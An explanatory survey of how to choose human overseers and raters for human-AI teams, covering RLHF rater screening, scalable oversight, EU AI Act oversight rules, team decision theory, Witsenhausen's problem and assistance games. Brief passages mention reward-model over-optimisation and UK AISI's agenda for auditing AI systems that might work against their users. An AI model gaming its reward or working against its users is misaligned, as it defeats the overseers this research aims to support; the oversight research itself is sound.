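# Choosing human overseers for the performance of the human-AI team

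## What does it mean to choose an overseer for the team?

Human oversight of AI means judging, correcting, approving or stopping what AI systems produce, and the people who do this are overseers. Some overseers are raters, whose judgements developers use to train or evaluate a system. Developers, employers and regulators mostly choose overseers for their solo skill, which is how well they do the task without the AI. But they usually want good joint performance, which is how well the person and the AI do the task together. The candidate with the most solo skill may not be the one who performs best with the AI.

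Suppose a company has to sort 100 factual claims into true and false. Its AI system has high confidence on 80 of them and gets 78 of those right. It has low confidence on the other 20 and gets 10 right, for a total of 88. The company wants a person to decide the 20 low-confidence claims and has two candidates. Working alone on all 100, candidate A gets 85 right and candidate B gets 75. But A relies on the same web pages as the AI and reaches the same verdict on each of the 20 claims, so the team with A stays at 88. B has worked in the trade the claims are about and gets 14 of the 20 right, which brings the team to 92.

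B is the better hire despite being the worse judge, but only in a suitable arrangement. If B could overrule the AI on all 100 claims, B would make the team's results worse. Choosing an overseer therefore means working out which person would most improve the team's results in a given arrangement, and how to tell before hiring.

### Where people enter

Many developers train language models on people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) had raters pick the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. They used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that scores summaries. The difference between two scores represents the log odds that a rater prefers the higher-scoring summary, so a difference of 0 means an even chance and a difference of 1 means about a 73% chance.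 The researchers then trained the summarising model to produce summaries with high scores. Raters' errors reach the final model through the reward model, which only approximates the raters' preferences. When the researchers optimised too hard against an early version of the reward model, its scores ended up negatively correlated with those preferences.

Raters also evaluate finished systems, sometimes under different instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed users' instructions. They told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

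Other overseers approve or stop actions. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, covers auditing AI systems that might be working against their users. The institute expects automated filters to screen activity first and people to confirm any costly response. Nearly everything an auditor sees may be harmless, which makes it hard to stay attentive enough to catch the rare exception. The agenda also lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots as sources of systematic error among raters. Such errors are worse than random ones because collecting more ratings from similar people does not average them away.

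### Overseeing a more capable system

RLHF works only as far as people can tell good output from bad. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on research at Google DeepMind, Bridgers (2024) described the worry as a crossing point after which people can no longer adequately supervise what models can generate. Scalable oversight is the attempt to keep human judgement useful beyond that point, usually by reducing a hard judgement to easier ones that people can still make reliably. Some researchers prefer the term "amplified oversight". Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) explain in *Human-AI Complementarity* that "scalable" can also mean covering many inputs, which is a different problem.

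*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists proposals including AI critics, which point out flaws in another system's output, and debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Recursive reward modelling and iterated amplification use AI assistants to help people supervise tasks too hard for them alone. In Constitutional AI, a model gives much of the feedback, following principles that people have written.

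Jain and colleagues tested a simpler arrangement, close to the one in the example above. They had an AI fact-checker and human raters judge 1,918 sentences from the answers of Google's Gemini models. The AI was right on 87.7% of them, individual raters on 75.1%, and a majority vote among raters on 80.6%. To measure the AI's confidence, they ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the share of valid runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the raters' majority vote was right more often than the AI, 71.3% of the time compared with 60.5%. Handing those sentences to the raters raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when the raters saw search results and quoted evidence but not the AI's verdict. When they also saw the verdict and the confidence score, they relied on the AI too much.

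The gain may not carry over to other work. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested several kinds of task and found that combining human and AI judgements added only 0.4 percentage points to the AI's own accuracy. The AI was wrong and the humans right on just 8.9% of items, so even a perfect rule for deciding whom to believe could not have added more than 8.9 points. But this limit depends on the raters as well as on the AI. Other people would have been right on other items, and a selection procedure could look for people who are right where the AI is wrong.

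### How organisations pick overseers now

The procedures that shaped current practice select raters who agree with the researchers. Stiennon and colleagues gave new raters paid training on a shared set of summaries, kept those who passed a threshold for speed and agreement with the researchers, and dismissed the weakest performers as the project went on. On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

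Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on both flagging and ranking, and a grade of 6 for the written answers. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes screening for the necessary skills as typical. In specialised fields, employers often screen by credentials, for example by having a doctor check diagnoses and a programmer review code.

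The EU AI Act sets a standard for overseers but doesn't specify how to test whether someone meets it. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. *Article 14*, in the same edition, requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret, override and stop them, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

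Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the Act to delay the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside the regulated products of Annex I, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026.

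All these criteria describe the person alone. Article 14 comes closest to considering the person and the system together, because it mentions automation bias, which arises only when a person works with a system. But it requires only that the provider make good oversight possible, not that anyone measure whether the person and the system decide better together than apart.

There are still good reasons to use solo tests. They are cheap, and an organisation can run them before the AI system exists. Where the researchers' own judgement defines the goal, as it did for Stiennon and colleagues, agreement with them is a fair check that a rater has understood it. It is less clear that higher agreement makes a rater more useful to the system that learns from the ratings. In the same project, leaving out the raters with poorer agreement did not improve the reward model. Dropping raters also shrinks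 the data, so their labels may have been worse than the others' but still worth keeping. Ouyang and colleagues found that a separate group of raters who had taken no screening test agreed with one another more often (77.3%) than the screened group did (72.6%). Screening was evidently not needed to produce consistent ratings, though consistent ratings are not necessarily correct.

### What happens when people and AI systems work together

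Testing people and AI systems separately is not enough to choose an overseer, because good individuals and good systems do not reliably make good teams. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. On the measures the experimenters chose, the combinations scored on average 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two did better alone.

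That analysis mostly covers systems older than today's language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers and extract data, and found the same pattern in 420 papers. Human-AI combinations outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the human alone and the AI alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because few experiments had tested the AI alone.

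The averages hide large differences between experiments. In the 2024 analysis, combinations beat both parties by 0.46 when people alone outperformed the AI, and fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI alone outperformed people. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used one design for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People made the final decision in nearly all the systems in the analysis, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

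This is to some extent an argument for solo skill. If the explanation is right, people far weaker than the AI will often overrule it when they shouldn't. But the comparison is between tasks, and someone choosing an overseer has to compare candidates for the same task. Finding out whether the best solo performers on that task are also the best partners requires measurements of individual people.

### Measuring what a person adds

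Probability theory can describe a person's contribution exactly. Suppose the AI gives a claim an 80% probability of being true. Candidate B is right about such claims 70% of the time, whether they are true or false, and B's errors are unrelated to the AI's evidence. B now judges the claim false. Bayesian updating revises the probability by multiplying the probability of each possibility by the chance that it would have led to B's judgment, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. "True" gets 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and "false" gets 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so the probability that the claim is true falls to 0.24 / 0.38, or 63%. If B had judged the claim true, the probability would have risen to 90%.

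Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from observing another. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, the uncertainty is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), which is 0.722 bits when p is 80%. B will answer "true" 62% of the time, which leaves 0.459 bits of uncertainty about x, and "false" 38% of the time, which leaves 0.949 bits. The average is 0.645 bits, so the mutual information between B's answer and x is 0.077 bits. Uncertainty has to fall on average but not for every answer, and here the answer "false" raises it.

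The value of information is the gain in expected payoff from acting with a signal instead of without it. If a correct verdict earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing, B's answer has zero value here, because "true" remains the better bet at 63% even after B says "false", so the verdict never changes. B's answer can have value under different stakes. Suppose that publishing a true claim earns 1 point, publishing a false one loses 3, and holding a claim back earns nothing. Without B, the best policy is to publish, for an expected 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. With B, the best policy is to publish only when B says "true", for an expected 0.56 − 0.18 = 0.38 points. B's answer is then worth 0.18 points.

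On the 20 low-confidence claims, the AI's verdict is as likely to be wrong as right, so there is one bit of uncertainty per claim. A repeats the AI's verdict and so removes none of it. B is right on 70% of these claims and removes about 0.12 bits per claim, if B is equally reliable when the AI is right and when it is wrong. With one point for each correct verdict, B's answers add 0.2 points per claim, which gives the four extra correct verdicts over 20 claims. A's better record on the other 80 claims affects neither figure, because the AI decides those.

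## How should team members act when each knows something different?

Candidate B's contribution to the fact-checking team was easy to compute because the AI would have decided the same 80 claims and handed over the same 20 with any partner. In many teams, every member has to choose how to act without knowing everything the others know, and the best choice for each depends on how the others act. Economists and control engineers have studied this problem since the 1950s, mostly for firms and sensor networks, but the mathematics is the same whether the members are people or machines.

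### The team decision problem

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed team theory in a series of papers and in their book *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). A team, in their sense, is a group whose members share one payoff but observe different things. A team decision problem starts with a state x. The probabilities of its possible values are known, but there may be no member who sees the state in full. Each member i makes an observation yᵢ that depends on the state. The information structure describes who observes what and how the observations are correlated. Each member's decision rule assigns an action aᵢ to every observation the member might make. The payoff depends on the state and on everyone's actions. The problem is to choose all the rules in advance to maximize the expected payoff.

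Because the team members share a payoff, none of them has a reason to mislead another, and the only difficulty is that they have different information. *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures* (Ui, 2008) notes that a shared payoff also means extra information never hurts a team that uses its best rules, since the members could always agree to ignore it. Groups whose members have different goals can end up worse off when they know more.

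### Radner's theorem

Comparing every possible combination of rules is feasible only for tiny problems. A simpler method is to improve one member's rule while holding the others fixed, then do the same for the next member, and continue until no member can improve the team's result by changing only their own rule. The resulting rules are called person-by-person optimal.

Rules that no member can improve alone may still be bad for the team. *How Homogeneous Should a Team Be?* (Prat, 1998) describes a firm that assembles its product from two components, each made by a separate division. Suppose the product sells for 3, each component costs 1 to make, and customers will buy up to 100 units. If both divisions make 50 components, the firm earns 50. Neither division can raise that profit alone, because making more would only add unsold parts and making fewer would lose sales. Yet if both made 100,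 the firm would earn 100.

Radner's paper "Team decision problems" (1962) gives conditions that rule out such traps, so that person-by-person optimal rules are optimal for the team. In Ui's restatement, the payoff must be concave and differentiable in the actions for almost every state, and the expected payoff must have a finite upper limit. Concave means that the payoff from the average of two sets of actions is never less than the average of their two payoffs. Suppose also that, under a given set of rules, no member could gain from a slight change in their own action, given their own observation. If the expected payoff stays finite under small changes to those rules, then no other set of rules does better.

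Comparing two hills shows why. On a smooth, rounded hill, a walker who can't climb by going north, south, east or west must be at the top. On a hill with a sharp diagonal ridge, the ground can fall away in all four directions even though the walker can still climb along the ridge. The two-component firm's profit has such a ridge. It is concave, but it has a kink wherever the two divisions make equal amounts, so it isn't differentiable there.

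The requirement that the payoff stay finite is awkward to check and fails in some applications. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) sets out the weaker conditions that Krainak and colleagues found in 1982. It also states that the best rules are unique if the payoff is strictly concave.

Radner proved a stronger result for what engineers call the linear-quadratic-Gaussian case. In this case, the payoff is quadratic and strictly concave, with fixed coefficients on the squares and products of actions, and all the unknown quantities and observations are jointly normal. Exactly one set of rules is then best, and it makes each member's action a linear function of their observation. Finding these rules only requires solving a set of linear equations.

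### A worked example

Two branch managers each decide how much to raise or cut their branch's output. Manager 1 sees x₁, the change in demand at branch 1, and manager 2 sees x₂, the change at branch 2. Neither sees the other's figure. The firm's payoff is

2(x₁a₁ + x₂a₂) − a₁² − a₂² − 2q·a₁a₂

The first term rewards each manager for moving output in the same direction as demand, and the squares make large changes costly. The last term connects the branches. If q is positive, expanding both at once costs extra, perhaps because they share a warehouse. If q is negative, expanding together saves money, perhaps through bulk discounts. The payoff is strictly concave when q is between −1 and 1. The demand changes are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r.

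Suppose manager 2 follows the rule a₂ = b·x₂ for some number b. Manager 1 sees x₁, expects x₂ to be r·x₁, and therefore expects a₂ to be b·r·x₁. Setting the derivative of manager 1's expected payoff with respect to a₁ to zero gives a₁ = (1 − q·b·r)·x₁. The problem is the same for both managers, so both use the same multiplier at the optimum. Then b = 1 − q·b·r, so b = 1/(1 + qr), and the best rule is aᵢ = xᵢ/(1 + qr). The expected payoff from any common multiplier b is 4b − 2b²(1 + qr), which equals 2/(1 + qr) when b = 1/(1 + qr).

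| Correlation r | Best action, q = 0.5 | Payoff, q = 0.5 | Best action, q = −0.5 | Payoff, q = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.71 × own figure | 1.43 | 1.67 × own figure | 3.33 |
| 0 | own figure | 2.00 | own figure | 2.00 |
| −0.8 | 1.67 × own figure | 3.33 | 0.71 × own figure | 1.43 |

If one branch leaves its output unchanged, the other branch's manager should set aᵢ = xᵢ, which earns the firm 1 on average. This is true for every q and r, so testing these managers alone would give them all the same score. But adding manager 2 to manager 1 earns the firm another 0.43 to 2.33, depending on q and r. A partner whose demand rises as the other's falls is the most valuable when the branches share a warehouse, but the ranking reverses when they share discounts.

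The rule that works best for a manager acting alone is wrong for a team, because each manager reacts fully to a rise in demand that the other has probably seen too, and together they overfill the warehouse. With q = 0.5 and r = 0.8, two managers who both follow the solo rule earn 1.2, compared with 1.43 under the best team rules and 1 for a single manager.

A manager's best rule depends on the rule the other manager uses, so no single team rule can be learned in advance and used with everybody. If manager 2 insists on acting as if alone, manager 1 does best with a multiplier of 0.6 rather than 0.71, and the firm earns 1.36. If manager 2 then adjusts to manager 1, and they keep taking turns, their successive multipliers are 0.6, 0.76, 0.70 and 0.72, eventually settling at 0.71. Radner's theorem guarantees that this is the best the team can do.

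How much the managers gain by talking depends on the same quantities. If both saw both figures, the best expected payoff would be (2 − 2qr)/(1 − q²). For q = 0.5, that is 1.60, 2.67 and 3.73 at correlations of 0.8, 0 and −0.8, which is 0.17, 0.67 and 0.40 more than without talking. Of these three cases, the gain is largest at zero correlation, where neither manager can guess anything about the other's figure from their own.

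A member's best decision rule and their value to the team both depend on how the members' actions combine in the payoff and on how their observations are correlated. Testing a member alone measures neither of these, so it can't determine their best rule or their value to the team.

### Should the members be alike?

In the example, the managers watched two different markets, but team members often watch the same thing and make errors about it. Ui discusses the economist Jacques Crémer's comparison of shared knowledge, where all members have the same information and so make the same error, with diversified knowledge, where their errors are independent.

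To illustrate this with the managers' payoff, suppose both branches face the same demand change x, with variance 1, and each manager sees x plus an error that also has variance 1. Each manager alone is now worth 0.5. By Ui's formula, the two together are worth 1/(1 + q) if they make the same error and 2/(2 + q) if their errors are independent. With the shared warehouse (q = 0.5), independent errors are better, at 0.80 compared with 0.67. With the shared discounts (q = −0.5), identical errors are better, at 2.00 compared with 1.33, because a manager who misjudges demand does less damage when the other makes the same mistake and their decisions still match.

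Crémer found that shared knowledge is better when actions are complements (more of one raises the gain from more of the other) and diversified knowledge is better when they are substitutes (more of one lowers that gain). Prat extended this beyond quadratic payoffs and normal errors in the working paper that became *Should a team be homogeneous?* (2002). In his model, a manager chooses people from several types to fill interchangeable jobs, and a person's type determines what they observe and their wage. If actions are complements, at least one best team consists entirely of one type. If actions are substitutes, at least one best team mixes two or more types, provided that the payoff is concave and at least two types tie for the best single-type team.

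The proof is short for two jobs. It compares a team with one person of each type to the two uniform teams that copy one member's type and instructions into both jobs. With complements, the two uniform teams together earn at least twice what the mixed team earns, and their average wage bill is the same as the mixed team's. At least one of them must therefore do at least as well as the mixed team. With substitutes, the inequality reverses, so the mixed team does at least as well as the average of the two uniform teams. Prat needs the tie because that average could combine one excellent type with one poor one, in which case the firm should hire only the excellent type.

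Research is Prat's example of substitutes. Two researchers look for a discovery that lies in one of two fields, and each divides their time between the fields. The chance of success rises with the square root of the total time the team spends in the right field, and success is certain if both spend all their time there. Each researcher has a hunch about which field is right. Graduates of the same university have the same hunch, while graduates of different universities have independent ones. If hunches are right 70% of the time, a pair from the same university succeeds at best 76.2% of the time, and a mixed pair 79.5%. To do this well, the pair from the same university has to hedge, putting only 84% of its time into the field it favours. Each researcher in the mixed pair can put 97% into their own favourite, because their hunches sometimes differ, which already spreads the team's effort.

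Prat's example of complements is an army, whose units need to read a situation the same way even if they all misread it. The theory therefore doesn't imply that diverse teams are generally better.

The theorem also assumes that members cannot talk between observing and acting, that they follow their instructions, and that their jobs are interchangeable. A person and an AI system seldom have interchangeable jobs. Prat points out that when jobs differ from the start, they favour a team of people who differ, whatever the payoff. The theorem therefore applies more directly to a panel of raters who all do the same work than to a single overseer and an AI.

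### Thresholds that depend on the partner

Much oversight consists of raising an alarm or staying silent, and engineers have a theory for teams that do this. *Detection with Distributed Sensors* (Tenney and Sandell, 1981) extended classical detection theory to several sensors by treating them as a team. *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors* (Tsitsiklis, 1987) describes a version in which each sensor makes its own observation and sends a short message to a centre, which then decides which hypothesis is true.

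With two hypotheses, an observation's likelihood ratio is its probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. If the sensors' observations are independent given the true hypothesis, the best rule for each sensor is to compare this ratio with a threshold and report which side it falls on. For a sensor working alone, the best threshold depends on the prior probabilities and how bad each kind of error is. In a team, it also depends on all the other sensors' thresholds, because a message matters only when it changes the final decision. The thresholds therefore have to satisfy a set of linked equations, one for each sensor, and the designer has to compare the solutions if there are several.

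Tsitsiklis gives an example with two identical sensors, recast here as two inspectors. A machine is either sound or faulty, with equal probability. Each inspector takes an independent reading of 1, 2 or 3. A sound machine gives a 1 in 80% of readings, a 2 in 20%, and never a 3. A faulty machine gives each number a third of the time. Each inspector can report only "sound" or "faulty" to a supervisor, who makes the best possible use of the two reports. A strict inspector reports "sound" only after a 1, and a lenient one after a 1 or a 2.

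| Inspectors | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| One strict | 26.7% |
| One lenient | 33.3% |
| Two strict | 23.6% |
| Two lenient | 22.2% |
| One strict, one lenient | 21.1% |

An inspector working alone does best with the strict rule. But two lenient inspectors do better than two strict ones, and a mixed pair does best of all, even though the inspectors have the same instruments and ability. So whichever rule one inspector follows, the other should follow the opposite one. The lenient inspector reports "faulty" only after a 3, which a sound machine never gives, so the supervisor can treat that report as proof. The strict inspector catches more faulty machines, but a "faulty" report from that inspector is weaker evidence.

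Tenney and Sandell had earlier given an example of identical sensors that need different thresholds, but it heavily penalized matching messages when the final verdict was wrong, which favors different thresholds. Tsitsiklis's example counts only errors, so the need for different rules comes from the information itself.

The advantage of different rules fades in large groups. Tsitsiklis proves that with two hypotheses and two possible messages, as the number of sensors grows, giving them all the same threshold becomes as good as any other arrangement, measured by how fast the error rate shrinks. With more hypotheses, different rules can still help, but a large group never needs more than M(M − 1)/2 of them for M hypotheses. In one of Tsitsiklis's cases with three hypotheses, each available rule separates one hypothesis from the other two, and the best large group assigns each rule to a third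 of the sensors.

These results require observations that are independent given the truth. Candidate A, who read the same web pages as the AI, would violate that condition. Without it, threshold rules may no longer be best, and finding the best rules becomes intractable even for two sensors.

### When actions carry information

So far no member's action has affected what another member observes. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a small problem in which one member's action does affect what another observes, and the results for quadratic payoffs and normal errors no longer hold.

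One player, the mover, sees a number x drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and shifts it by a₁. The other player, the guesser, sees the new position x + a₁ with added noise of variance 1 and makes a guess a₂ of that position. The team's loss is k²a₁² for the shift plus the squared error of the guess. The player who knows the exact position is therefore also the only one penalized for the size of their action.

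In the standard case, σ is 5 and k is 0.2. If both players use linear rules, the lowest expected cost is 0.96. The mover can do better by shifting every number to +5 or −5, whichever is nearer. The average squared shift is about 10.1, which adds 0.04 × 10.1 = 0.40 to the cost. The guesser only has to distinguish two positions ten units apart, and almost never confuses them when the noise has variance 1. The total cost is therefore about 0.40, less than half that of the best linear rules. Rules with more steps do better still. *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Kron, Gattami and colleagues, 2012) reports a cost of 0.1669, the lowest known at the time.

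The mover's action changes the position and also makes it easier for the guesser to read. A person who corrects an AI system may be in a similar situation, since the correction both repairs an output and gives the system evidence of what the person wants. Radner's theorem doesn't apply, because the guesser's observation now depends on the mover's rule. The loss is still quadratic in the actions, but the expected loss is no longer bowl-shaped over the possible rules, so a pair of rules that neither player can improve alone may be far from the best pair.

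*The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) shows exactly when this happens. For every σ there is a critical value of k. At or above it, the penalty for shifting outweighs the benefit of signalling, and one pair of linear rules is best. Below it, every best rule for the mover is nonlinear. The critical value is zero when σ is at most 0.5, and approaches 2 as σ grows. At σ = 5 it is about 1.98, so the standard case, with k = 0.2, is well inside the nonlinear region. Lu and Li also proved that no best rule for the mover in that region can be defined by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. Any function defined that way eventually settles into a steady trend as x grows, whereas the best rule's ratio of new position to old never stops fluctuating.

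Lu and Li cite a result by Ho and Chu that linear rules remain best even when members' actions affect what others observe, provided that payoffs are quadratic, errors are normal and the information is partially nested. Information is partially nested if, whenever one member's action affects what another observes, the second member also knows everything the first knew when acting. The first member then has nothing to signal to the second. Witsenhausen's problem doesn't meet this condition because the guesser doesn't know x.

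### How hard it is to find the best rules

Even when best rules exist, finding them may take too long. Computer scientists call a problem NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a large class of other problems that seem to have none. NP-complete problems are the NP-hard ones whose solutions are quick to check.

Team problems become computationally hard at a surprisingly small size. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, in *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols*, studied whether two distant agents can reach compatible decisions without communicating. A computer can settle this quickly if each agent has two options, but the problem is NP-complete if one of them has three. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985), in *Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, add that with three agents it is NP-complete even if each has only two options.

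Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1986) proved in *Intractable Problems in Control Theory* that a whole-number version of Witsenhausen's problem is also NP-complete. *On the Inapproximability of the Discrete Witsenhausen Problem* (2019) shows that, with n equally likely starting numbers and up to n² equally likely noise values, even finding rules whose cost is within a factor of almost n² of the minimum is NP-hard. The original problem, with its normal distributions, is easier to approximate. Lu and Li cite work by Grover, Park and Sahai that comes within a constant factor of the lowest cost for all values of k and σ.

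Problems with many steps are harder still. In a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, several agents who share one payoff act repeatedly in a changing situation, and each sees only part of it. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents and a fixed number of steps. It follows, without any unproved assumption, that no algorithm can solve every such problem in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size.

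The same problem with a single agent belongs to PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common picture of the situation. A single agent can summarise everything it has seen as a set of probabilities and act on that. Several agents with private observations have no such shared summary, so each has to allow for everything the others might have seen. If a communication channel makes all observations public, the team can plan as if it were one agent.

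Partial communication offers no such guarantee. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) studied several restricted kinds of problem, such as those in which the agents' observations are independent. Some of these can be solved quickly. Letting the agents communicate did not change the worst-case difficulty of any kind they studied, though it could still improve the team's results.

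These results cover the worst case, and many small or well-structured teams are easy to analyse, as the two managers were. But an organisation that pairs a person with an AI system rarely knows the payoff function and correlations needed for the calculation, and even if it did, it might be unable to finish the calculation. It will usually have to try people out with the system and measure their joint performance.

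## Can a person who does worse alone make the team do better?

In team theory, a member who does worse alone can be the better teammate, but the standard examples involve managers and sensors. AI researchers have built similar models of a person working with a machine. In some, the person knows what they want and the machine has to infer it, while in others the person is still learning what they want too. Both kinds include people who do worse than others alone but better with the machine, although most of these people are simulated and their advantage depends on how accurately the machine models them.

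### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined what researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same situation and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter w that describes what the human wants. The human knows w, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. Each sees the other's actions. The robot therefore has a reason to learn w and the human has a reason to reveal it, even though the rules include nothing about learning or teaching.

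This is a team decision problem with many steps, and such problems are usually intractable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that assistance games are easier than most, because w is the only information the players don't share. At least one optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's probabilities for w, so a single planner can work out both strategies. These strategies perform as well as any the pair could agree on before the human learns w.

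Inverse reinforcement learning is a way of working out what someone wants from what they do. It usually assumes that the person acts like an expert working alone, who collects as much reward as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a small example to show that such an expert can be a worse partner than someone who gives up a little reward to teach.

In the example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth w and a staple is worth 1 − w, where w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

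An expert makes two of whichever item is worth more. If w is 0.49, the expert makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that w is somewhere below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the human had made one of each item, worth 1, the robot would have inferred that the two were about equally valuable and made 50 of each, worth 50. The team's total would have been 4.08 higher, even though the human's own items would have been worth 0.02 less.

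Making one of each always leads to a total of 51, while making two staples leads to 92(1 − w) and making two paperclips to 92w. The human should therefore make one of each whenever w is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. An expert does so only when w is exactly 0.5. Averaged over all values of w, teaching lowers the value of the human's own output from 1.5 to 1.494 and raises the team's total from 69 to 69.27. The human can also teach too much. If the human made one of each whenever w was between 1/3 and 2/3, the team's average would fall to 68.1.

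The gain is small here, but the example is only meant to prove that acting like an expert isn't always the best response to a robot programmed to treat the human as an expert. In a larger simulation, a human steered a robot around a grid for half the game, and the robot then continued alone. The expert went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A teaching strategy that also visited other rewarding areas gave the robot a better estimate of the rewards. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, robots lost less reward after watching the teaching strategy than after watching the expert.

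The result also depended on the value the robot assumed for the human's rationality parameter, β, which measures how reliably someone picks the better option. If the robot assumes that β is zero, it treats every action as random and learns nothing. If it assumes that β is infinite, it expects many different values of w to produce the same path, so the human can't show it which of them is correct. The teaching strategy worked best when the robot assumed a value in between.

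Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found the same pattern when they solved larger assistance games in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The human teaches, the robot interprets the human's actions as teaching, and the human gets more of what they want.

### Real people also teach

People act differently when they know that someone will learn from what they do. In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026), which reports experiments first presented in 2016, 60 people moved through a grid of coloured tiles to a goal. Each of three colours was either safe or took away two points, which made eight possible reward functions. The participants knew which colours were safe. Half just did the task. The other half were showing it to a partner. The partner would apply the lesson to a different grid, and the partner's points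 would count towards the participant's bonus.

People doing the task took efficient routes, while people demonstrating it wandered across several safe colours and revisited tiles more often (1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10). Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. Although the algorithm assumes that people are just doing the task, it learned the rewards more accurately from the demonstrators. People lost no points for detours over safe tiles, and the two groups won about the same number, so this is evidence that equally good performers can differ as teachers, not that worse performers teach better.

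### A person who is still learning

In an assistance game, the human knows w from the start. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies people who have to discover what they want by trying things, such as someone experimenting with ways to arrange a desk.

A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, or arms, that pay out at different unknown rates. A player has to divide a limited number of pulls between trying arms out and using the one that looks best. Regret is the total reward the player loses, on average, by not pulling the best arm every time. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

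1. The human suggests an arm, based on the arms pulled so far and what they paid.
2. The robot sees the suggestion and pulls that arm or a different one.
3. The human sees which arm the robot pulled and what it paid. The robot doesn't see the payment.

The robot can always match the human's solo performance by pulling whichever arm the human suggests. To do better, it has to infer what the human has seen from those suggestions.

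If the human already knows the best arm and only slips occasionally, the robot can simply pull the arm that the human has suggested most often. Its total regret then stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. But Chan and colleagues proved that the same rule can fail with a human who is still learning. If the human always suggests the arm that has paid best so far, the pair can settle on a bad arm after a few unlucky results and never leave it. The robot can prevent this by making sure that every arm gets tried now and then. The regret per round then shrinks to zero, as long as the human suggests the arm with the best average more often than any other.

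### Win-stay-lose-shift

Some poor players are even easier to help. Suppose each pull pays either 1 or 0. A win-stay-lose-shift player sticks with an arm after it pays and switches to another at random after it doesn't. This player forgets everything except the last result and never settles on one arm.

If one arm gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 40%, the player stays on the better arm for an average of 5 rounds at a time and on the worse one for 1.67. A quarter of all pulls therefore go to the worse arm, and each loses 0.4 of a reward on average, so regret grows by 0.1 per round throughout the game. A competent learner's regret grows much more slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

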